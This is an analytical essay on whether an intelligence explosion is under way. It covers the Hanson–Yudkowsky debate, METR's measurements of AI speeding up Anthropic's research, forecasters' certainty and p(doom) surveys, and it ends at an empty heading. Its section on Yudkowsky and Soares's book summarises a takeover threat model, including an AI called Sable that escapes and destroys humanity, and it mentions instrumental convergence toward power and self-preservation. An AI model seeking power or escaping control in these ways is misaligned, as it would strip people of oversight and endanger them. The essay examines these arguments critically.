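If an intelligence explosion is possible, it might happen within a single project or across the whole economy. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this at length in late 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for at the time. Yudkowsky thought a single project could go from obscurity to overwhelming superiority in weeks or even hours, which Hanson thought very unlikely.

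Yudkowsky's case rested on thresholds and recursion. Evolution turned the ancestor we share with chimpanzees into human beings by enlarging the brain a few times over, without greatly changing its basic design. That small change had disproportionate effects, including cities and moon rockets. He also used the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, as an analogy. Each splitting atom set off an average of 1.0006 more, so the reaction kept doubling. At slightly under 1, it would have died away. An AI able to rewrite itself might cross a similar threshold before its rivals did.

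Hanson argued from economic history. The human economy took hundreds of thousands of years to double when people foraged, about a thousand when they farmed, and about fifteen once they had industry. He thought another jump was a real possibility, after which the economy might double in weeks or months. But no single tribe or firm had kept the gains from the earlier jumps to itself. In his view, innovation consists of many modest improvements that different people make, sell and copy, and a lone project can't produce most of them. He offered the example of Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. Engelbart's team invented the mouse and much else, but this did not give it power over the rest of the world.

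Hanson and Yudkowsky came close to agreeing on what divided them, but ended without settling it. If general intelligence depends on a few deep insights, one team might find the last of them and leap ahead, but if it depends on a mass of accumulated knowledge and parts, everyone will advance more or less together. So far AI's development looks more like what Hanson described, with enormous investment, vast amounts of human writing as training data, and several companies close behind one another. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that models anyone can download trail the best closed ones by four months. However, Yudkowsky's claim was about what happens after AI can improve itself unaided, so the companies' current standing can't refute it.

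In the growth model, the advantage from a four-month lead grows or shrinks depending on r. If two projects follow the r = 2 example and share nothing with each other, the leader's software is 23 per cent better when the follower starts. By the follower's month 35 it is nine times better, though the lead is still four months. At r = 0.5, the leader's advantage shrinks from 33 per cent to about 8 per cent over the same period. Yudkowsky's scenario therefore requires both that r stay above 1 and that the leader keep its discoveries secret. If discoveries leak, or if the leader sells access to its AI and rivals use it for their own research, the gap stays smaller. Hanson's objection is more about leaks than about r.

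### What logic can settle

Parts of the argument can be proved. If each generation of machines can improve on the last by at least a fixed proportion, a long enough series will pass any given level. If r stays above 1, automated software research accelerates. No experiment could overturn either statement. It is equally certain that full automation doesn't guarantee an explosion, so Good was wrong to write "unquestionably".

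The rest depends on quantities that are measurable, at least in principle: the value of r and how quickly it falls, how much experiments must grow as models grow, how much further software can improve, and which abilities improve along with skill at AI research. AI companies hold most of the relevant figures. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve and how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and running AI systems. From the rough figures already public, they estimate that the loop has about three-fifths of the strength needed for self-sustaining acceleration, and that this share is rising. Chalmers's defeaters are a separate matter, because governments and companies have yet to decide whether to stop, and nobody can predict that decision from a proof or an estimate of r.

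## Has AI begun to speed up its own development?

People often confuse three claims about AI and its own development: that AI writes much of the code at the companies that build it, that it makes their research faster, and that each gain in speed leads to a larger one. The companies' figures leave little doubt that AI writes much of their code. There is good evidence that AI has sped up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, though how much is uncertain. Only the third claim describes an intelligence explosion, and nobody has yet shown that it is true.

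### From more code to more research

Tom's Hardware reported that by the middle of 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its software. On the hardest and vaguest coding tasks, it succeeded 76 per cent of the time in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview multiplied it by about 52 in April 2026.

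Engineers at Anthropic now produce about eight times as much code per day as they did a few years ago. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it counts lines and ignores their quality. Thomas Kwa of METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests leading AI models, estimated the effect on research. Kwa (2026) assumed that a line of code is as good and as concise as before, and found that every standard economic model then implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. The result depends heavily on the assumption about quality, since wordier code would inflate it.

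When METR (2026) surveyed people who use AI at work, the median answer was that AI had made them three times as fast but had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question. This may be because they are quickly doing many things they would otherwise not have bothered to do.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what a fourfold speed-up would mean. Anthropic would have to be just as well off if its technical staff had no AI but did all their work, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The essay concludes that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to have achieved this.

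OpenAI's results are uneven too. Its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), announced that the company had built an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue, and OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than its counts of code and experiments. It published more measurements in November. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75 per cent of the complex coding tasks involved in running trained models.

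### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Counts of code measure an input to research. To find out whether that input was making the models improve faster, METR placed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

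METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into a single score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

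Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. If METR includes other companies' models, the estimate falls to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals'. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

The cause of the change is harder to establish. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train a model) does not explain it, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check that guess, because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it, along with most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed information that could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

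The LessWrong writer nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, pointing out that OpenAI's scores also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Developers train these models to work through a problem step by step, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Nobody credited coding agents with that earlier jump, because the agents of the time were not good enough. Anthropic's scores showed no such jump until late 2025, so perhaps Anthropic made the same discovery a year later. METR also thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, so the disagreement is over what has kept the pace up since. METR was in a good position to judge because it saw Anthropic's internal data on reinforcement learning, but its readers cannot check its judgment against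 that data.

Another LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), replotted the public graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the points also fit a one-off jump when Anthropic built its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. On this reading, progress still sped up, but by less.

Anthropic sounded more certain in public than in private about how much AI had sped up its work. In its public August report, the company wrote that AI had sped up the work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR was allowed to read and which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. A factor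 of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress through AI as a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold.

### Algorithms or compute?

A developer can improve a model by training it with more computing power or by finding algorithms that get more out of the same power. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says algorithms have contributed more in recent years. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were the best in the world when they appeared. Outsiders have usually overestimated the computing power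 behind these models, which would have led them to underestimate how much the algorithms contributed.

The split matters because automated researchers can write better algorithms today but can't quickly produce more chips. It also determines how much help from AI it would take to double the overall pace. Suppose that algorithms supplied half of past progress and that training compute keeps growing at its old rate. Progress from algorithms must then triple for the total to double. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes the reasoning a step further. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own labour, and if the two matter equally, progress in algorithms grows only with the square root of labour. Tripling it on a fixed supply of experiments therefore takes nine times the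 labour. The same sum for other splits gives:

| Share of past progress due to algorithms | Speed-up in algorithms needed to double the total | Speed-up in researchers' labour needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One third | 4 times | 16 times |
| One half | 3 times | 9 times |
| Two thirds | 2.5 times | about 6 times |
| Four fifths | 2.25 times | about 5 times |

If Kaplan is right, the lower rows are more accurate. Cotra settles on a speed-up of roughly ten times, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, but calls the figure very uncertain. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

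The calculation also gives anyone who doubts that researchers now do ten days' work in a day a reason to doubt that AI caused most of the doubling. Redwood Research found even a fourfold gain too large to believe. The staff's figure only weakly supports Cotra's estimate, since METR's survey suggests that people think they have sped up by much more than the value of their work has increased.

Chips matter as well as algorithms, because researchers need chips for experiments. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

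### Longer tasks

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, which expresses an AI agent's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete. METR pays skilled professionals to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success varies with task length. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50 per cent chance of success.

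METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against several misreadings. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works, and agents are usually several times faster. Nor can an agent with that horizon necessarily do whatever an employee does in two hours. METR times people who are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day, and uses tasks whose answers a computer can check. Agents do worse on messier work. The horizon is also not a sharp boundary. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a person between an hour and a half and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

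The time horizons of the best models have doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This is very fast, but steady doubling is not an intelligence explosion. Each doubling may also not represent the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If anything, this makes recent progress more impressive, because the best models passed 30 minutes some time ago.

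By May 2026 the tasks had become too easy for the best models, and METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. The models kept improving exponentially on tasks with checkable answers, but did much worse where success is hard to define. For example, METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

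This weakness could limit self-improvement. Developers can use reinforcement learning wherever a computer can check the answer, which helps to explain the rapid gains in coding and mathematics. A computer can't quickly check whether a research direction is a good choice. If AI's ability to choose directions lags behind its coding, people will still limit the pace of AI research, however much code AI writes.

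### Choosing experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how well models decide which experiments to run, a skill that lies between coding and choosing a research direction. They gave models eight open-ended problems like those AI companies work on. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent always carried out the work, so that a model could not score higher by being better at programming. Each attempt stopped after 40 hours of use of an H100, a powerful AI chip, or 120 hours of elapsed time. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

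Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, meaning it could reach their scores with less than half the experimental computing power. It cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt. The confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were only eight problems, but it lies entirely above 1. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, up from every fourteen months before that.

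This reduced need for experiments matters for the argument that a shortage of chips will prevent an explosion, because halving the number of experiments a researcher needs has the same effect as doubling the chips available to run them. But the same study found no acceleration in the models' final scores, which kept doubling about every fourteen and a half months. Both findings can be right if extra experiments raise a score only slowly, since a slightly better model can then match its rival's score with far fewer experiments. How fast AI is improving on this test therefore depends on whether one measures final scores or the number of experiments needed to reach a given score.

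TasteVal used problems that people had already chosen. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came closer to testing whether models can choose problems well, by asking them which of two safety research proposals was better. Experienced researchers agreed with one another about 77 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The test used only 92 pairs and treated researchers' opinions as the right answer, but its result is consistent with METR's finding about judgement.

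### Do the gains compound?

If AI research had moved to a new, faster pace, a graph of capability scores would bend once and then run straight, whereas in an intelligence explosion it would keep bending upwards. METR's figure of 1.9 can't be used to distinguish the two, because it compares the average pace before October 2025 with the average since. nostalgebraist sees a single bend in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores, with roughly straight lines on either side. If each jump in pace had set off a larger one, OpenAI's scores should have shown a second jump by now.

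Cotra would reply that even straight-line progress is significant, because as ideas get harder to find, AI has to contribute more and more just to keep progress at twice its old rate. Cotra thinks AI's help is already growing, and writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. But AI's help would lead to an explosion only if it grew faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas, and Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the feedback loop is still too weak for that.

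The writer Ramez Naam argues that AI is much further from running its own research than the best-known graphs suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's time horizons with records of how agents perform on real work inside OpenAI and Google. For the best models of 1 September, the extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 per cent reliability. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the figure inside OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the figure inside Google (about 9 minutes). When he compares estimates for the same models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. He also finds that the gap has been widening.

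Part of the gap comes from demanding 80 per cent reliability. If a quarter of real requests fail because they are vague or because the agent lacks access to some file, even a highly capable agent cannot succeed 80 per cent of the time, however short the task. By OpenAI's count, agents complete nearly half of research tasks lasting two to four hours, so at 50 per cent reliability the horizon is probably closer to two hours than to 12 minutes. Naam's critics also objected that some of the recorded tasks were impossible, and that Anthropic, which has not published comparable data, may be well ahead.

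Even so, Naam has good evidence against the idea that AI will soon do research without people, though that evidence doesn't count against METR's finding. An agent that needs checking every 15 minutes can still greatly speed up the person who checks it, as long as checking takes less time than doing the work.

An intelligence explosion might also matter less than its name suggests. The economics writer Noah Smith raised this possibility in the title of his 20 November post, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* If the explosion were limited to the "narrow" abilities in Cunningham and colleagues' model, most of the economy might change slowly. That would weaken the claim that superintelligence must be very good or very bad for humanity, but not the claim that it is near.

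### Researchers who expected less

Several AI researchers have recently found that their forecasts were too cautious. In January 2026, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, Cotra predicted that the longest at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, and gave a 20 per cent chance that it would exceed 40. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra reported that a newer model had reached about twelve hours and called the January forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. The estimate for the new model is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, but Cotra thought the direction of the forecasting error was clear.

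METR's assessment surprised other specialists as well. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was not surprised, and asks why specialists had discounted what people inside the companies had been saying for months.

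These admissions deserve some weight because the people making them had thought hard about the question and did not want to be wrong in public. They are evidence that progress has been faster than careful outsiders expected, but not that it compounds, since a one-off doubling of its pace would have surprised the same people just as much.

### What would "in the singularity" mean?

In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said we are "in the singularity". Whether he was right depends on which of the three schools' definitions of the term he was using.

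If he meant that technological change is accelerating itself, the statement is close to true of AI research. The evidence from Anthropic supports it, but a doubling at one company is limited evidence for naming an era.

As Vinge defined it, the Singularity begins when minds greater than ours make the future unforeseeable. The statement was false by that standard. AI is better than people at some kinds of work, perhaps including designing experiments, but it is still worse at judging research, and people still decide what the companies do next. Forecasters have been wrong about the pace of progress, but by a factor of about two, which is an ordinary error.

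If Altman meant that an intelligence explosion has begun, he may be right, but nobody could have known it in July, when a temporary speedup would have looked the same. Researchers could test the claim by measuring the pace of progress over several periods and adjusting for growth in computing power. If Anthropic's pace doubled again by late 2027 because of AI, and then doubled again in less time, people could reasonably say that the explosion was under way in 2026. If it stayed at about twice the old rate, Altman would have mistaken a faster pace for an explosion.

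## How certain are the believers, and how certain are other experts?

The complaint that Singularitarians are too certain is partly right, because some of them have made predictions without hedging. But most were certain about only one or two of the five claims: that superintelligence is possible, that it is near, that it will come fast, that it will be very good or very bad, and that people must act now. Several also attached conditions that their critics tend to leave out.

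### What the best-known proponents wrote

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) divides people who expect AI to transform society into a "strong" camp, which considers the transformation inevitable, and a "weak" camp, which considers it likely. It places Vinge and Kurzweil in the strong camp and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, in the weak one.

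Kurzweil is rightly counted among the believers who are certain, because his forecast doesn't depend on any condition that might fail. In 2001 he called the Singularity our "destiny", and he traces the pattern behind it from the Big Bang to a time when intelligence fills the universe. He expects computers to match human intelligence by 2029 and the Singularity to follow in the mid-2040s.

Vinge is a less clear case. In 1983 he wrote as if the outcome were settled and called the technical route to it "not important". By 1993 he considered the Singularity inevitable only if it was possible. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, which is a confident forecast but allows that he could be wrong. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* overstates his confidence when it attributes "near-term certainty" to him and reports that he expected the event by 2030 "at the absolute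 latest".

Bostrom argued in 2009 that technology would carry humanity into a "posthuman" condition if current trends continued and superintelligence was feasible. He thought both conditions were likely but not guaranteed. In the preface to *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that did most to spread concern about AI among scientists and executives, he warned that many of its points were probably wrong. Fisher and Severini suspect that a belief in the direction of history still shapes the book's argument. If they are right, his premises are open to challenge, but he still did not claim certainty.

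*AI 2027* (2025), the best-known recent forecast, is a story by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues that describes month by month how AI might reach superintelligence. In one ending it exterminates humanity, and in another people slow down and keep control. They open by predicting, without qualification, that within a decade superhuman AI will change the world more than the Industrial Revolution did. They are more careful about dates, and in a note added in November 2025 they explain that 2027 was their most likely single year for AGI and that their median estimates were later.

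A date in a paper's title doesn't show how likely the forecaster thinks that date is, or where the median falls. The most likely year can be far from the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028 and 10 per cent in 2029, and spreads most of the rest thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the forecaster thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that AGI will not arrive that year, and the median falls after 2029.

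Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write the scenario, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at one in five on one occasion and one in three on another, as Pinker notes in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). Pinker, who rejects such forecasts, says Alexander has given no date for this, and himself suggests 2027, then six weeks away. But 2027 was forecast as the most likely year for AGI. In the scenario's worse ending, AI kills humanity in mid-2030.

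Company heads mix confidence and doubt too. Amodei (2024), who runs Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable" unless the risks derail everything, but he called his picture of its benefits a set of guesses. He also disliked hearing AI leaders talk like prophets leading their people to salvation. Sam Altman said unconditionally that we are "in the singularity".

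| Who | Prediction | Stated strength | Condition or hedge | Claim concerned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence within about thirty years | Certain to come if it can; confident of the date | It may be impossible | Possible, near |
| Kurzweil, 2001 to 2024 | Human-level AI by 2029, Singularity in the mid-2040s | "Destiny" | None | Possible, near |
| Bostrom, 2009 | A "posthuman" condition | Likely | Trends continue and superintelligence is feasible | Possible |
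| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Superintelligence kills everyone | Close to certain | Somebody builds it with methods like today's | Very good or very bad |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025 | AGI in 2027, superintelligence soon after | Most likely single year | Medians later; one of many possible futures | Near, fast |
| Alexander | AI wipes out humanity | 20 to 33 per cent | No date given | Very good or very bad |
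| Amodei, 2024 | AI development continues | "Seems inevitable" | Unless the risks derail everything | Possible |

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Critics who want an example of certainty now usually choose *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely based on current techniques", and with anything like the present understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die. They insist that this is not hyperbole.

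Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction concerns the outcome of superintelligence, not its date. It does not apply if nobody builds superintelligence, or if researchers first learn to build it by methods they understand far better. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish easy predictions from hard ones. Anyone can predict that an ice cube in hot water will melt, but not where each molecule will go. They consider it hard to predict when superintelligence would arrive, what exactly it would want and how it would kill people. They compare their position to that of an amateur playing a top chess program, who can be sure of losing without foreseeing a single move.

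Their case for near-certainty has four steps:

1. Engineers grow modern AI instead of designing it. They adjust billions of numbers until the output improves, without knowing what any of the numbers do, so they cannot write a goal into the machine or read one out of it.
2. Training a system to behave in some way does not give it the matching goal. Evolution favoured people who sought out energy-rich food, and their descendants invented sweeteners with no energy in them. An AI would likewise end up wanting something its makers never intended.
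3. Very few of the things it might want are best achieved with human beings alive and in control of the planet's resources, and a superintelligence would win any conflict over them.
4. Engineers normally learn from failures. Here they can test an AI only while it is too weak to overpower them, and the first failure after that is the last.

The middle of the book tells a story about an AI called Sable that escapes and destroys humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares offer it as one illustration out of many, because they think nearly every route ends the same way. Finding the story far-fetched doesn't refute the four steps, but the story doesn't support them either.

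Some of the stronger objections came from reviewers who agree that AI could be catastrophic. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, considers the risk of an AI takeover enormously important, but he found the comparison with evolution weak. Evolution could not foresee anything, whereas developers can choose the training data, watch a model in many situations and to some extent look inside it. He also objected that the book moves too easily from saying an AI's goals will be imperfect to saying they will be lethal. Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, disputed the fourth step. She argued that the claim that humanity has only one try depends on AI leaping suddenly from harmless to overwhelming, and that the book hardly defends this assumption. If abilities grow gradually, researchers can learn from the failures of systems that are dangerous but not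 yet unstoppable.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied to Collier that even gradual progress must eventually reach a system whose failure nobody can undo. This is true, but it doesn't restore the near-certainty. How likely people are to fail at that point depends on how much they have learned from slightly weaker systems, which depends on how quickly AI improves. Both objections leave the book with a serious argument that disaster is possible, perhaps even likely, but a reader has to accept every step with very little doubt to conclude that "everyone dies".

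The computer scientist Cal Newport made a different complaint about an interview Yudkowsky gave to promote the book. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport objects that Yudkowsky never explains how anyone will create a superintelligence, and compares him to a speaker who discusses fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus without showing that cloning one is possible. Newport suspects that after ChatGPT appeared, people who had long asked what would happen *if* superintelligence came began asking what would happen *when* it did. A safety researcher replied in the comments that he doubted today's language models would lead to superintelligence. He still gave about even odds that it would exist within twenty years, thought anything from 20 to 80 per cent reasonable, and considered that plenty of reason to plan.

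The book's title begins with "if", so Newport's objection does not contradict it. The objection counts more against the book's demand that governments halt the development of stronger AI now, because a halt is harder to justify if superintelligence is a century away. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody can tell how far away it is.

Someone who is 98 per cent sure that superintelligence would kill everyone if it were built in the relevant way, but sees only a 50 per cent chance that anybody will build it that way, should put the chance of extinction by this route at 49 per cent. Published lists give Yudkowsky's overall estimate as more than 95 per cent. If that figure is unconditional, he must also be at least 95 per cent sure that humanity will build superintelligence, a political prediction for which the book's four steps provide no evidence.

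### What a p(doom) measures

A person's "p(doom)" is their stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compiles a list of these estimates from secondary sources. It runs from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9 per cent, through Yudkowsky and then Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety at more than 80, down to the AI pioneer Yann LeCun at less than 0.01. Most of the rest are well inside that range, including Yoshua Bengio at 20, Geoffrey Hinton at 10 to 20, Amodei at 10 to 25 and Elon Musk at 10 to 30.

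These estimates cover different outcomes. The list's figure of 46 per cent for Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher, is his 2023 estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in any way within ten years of building powerful AI. On the same occasion he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, quotes him as giving a "50/50 chance of doom" shortly after human-level AI arrives, and quotes Hinton as giving 10 to 50 per cent. Christiano can sound twice as worried depending on which of his statements a writer quotes.

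People inside the companies have recently spoken more openly, though seldom with near-certainty. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more, which he calls "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). An Anthropic safety researcher put it at more than 10 per cent within ten years (Tom's Hardware, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*). In September 2026 Christiano spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control in the very near term (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026).

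Joint statements are milder still. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which many leading researchers signed in 2023, calls for the world to treat the risk as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but gives no probability. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 employees of AI companies signed, describes "a real risk" that AI will outpace people's ability to control it, and acknowledges that the speed-up is hard to predict. Such statements must be vague enough for people with very different levels of confidence to sign, so readers can learn little from them about how sure any one signatory is.

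Public wording may also understate what insiders think. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that September, wrote that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces the post. Coxon worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so he was in a position to know, but this is one person's account of private conversations. He also claimed only that his colleagues believe AI *could* kill everyone by the end of the decade.

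### Surveys of researchers

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) was an early attempt to measure what AI researchers in general believe, which lists of famous names can't show. The median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075, and about a one in three chance that the superintelligence to follow would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Only 170 of the 549 people invited responded. The response rate was 65 per cent among people who had attended AGI conferences but 10 per cent among members of a Greek AI association, so the combined figures overrepresent people who already took AGI seriously.

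AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has since run much larger surveys. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports on the 2,778 who took part. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Yet 68 per cent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of that group put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent or more.

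AI Impacts assigned each respondent at random to one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

| Cause and period | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Future advances in AI, at any time | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future advances in AI, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, at any time | 10% | 19.4% |

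The last row should not be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which advances in AI could destroy humanity. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the pattern suggests that describing a particular cause makes disaster seem more likely. It also suggests that the answers are rough impressions, and that a gap between 5 and 10 per cent may reflect only how the questions were worded.

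The gap between median and mean shows how widely researchers disagree. For the question in the first row, half the respondents answered 5 per cent or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 27 per cent for the mean to reach 16.2. Reporting only that "AI researchers give a 5 per cent chance of extinction" leaves out the large minority whose estimates are several times higher and the many who put the risk near zero.

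The wording of the question changes the dates even more. Researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two events should arrive at about the same time, yet the answers are 69 years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that the first date had also moved from 2060 to 2047 since the previous survey, about fourteen months earlier. Any one of these dates, cited as the expert view, reflects a particular wording and survey year.

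### Who answers, and who does not

Critics suspect that worried people are more willing to fill in such surveys. They also object, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports, that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea. Katja Grace, who runs the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the 2023 response rate of 15 per cent was normal or high for a mailing of that size. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 95 per cent of people who began answering reached the end, so very few can have quit because of the questions about extinction.

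Her best evidence comes from respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5 per cent, so the headline figure was not produced by people devoted to the cause. But we cannot tell from this comparison how the 85 per cent who did not respond would have answered, and there are enough of them to change any median. The same evidence also weakens the survey as expert testimony, since people who have barely considered a question are not experts on it. Many researchers do not know the main arguments. In a smaller survey of AI experts, only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would all tend to seek power and self-preservation. Grace sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. She values them mainly because they disprove the once common claim that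 nobody who works in AI is worried.

Openly self-selected groups give far higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending a Harvard talk on the subject gave a mean estimate of 50.5 per cent before it began, about three times the researchers' mean on a similar question.

More than 4,000 AI researchers responded to a rival survey by University College London, which asked mostly about attitudes. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, sums up the answer as "our survey suggests not". The UCL team complained that a few powerful people drown out the wide range of opinion in the field, according to Tech Brew (2025). Grace counters that their response rate was only 4 per cent and that they discarded a fifth of the completed surveys, though she is defending her own work. The two results can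 be reconciled, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent when asked for a number and still spend the day worrying about misinformation or jobs.

### The newest results

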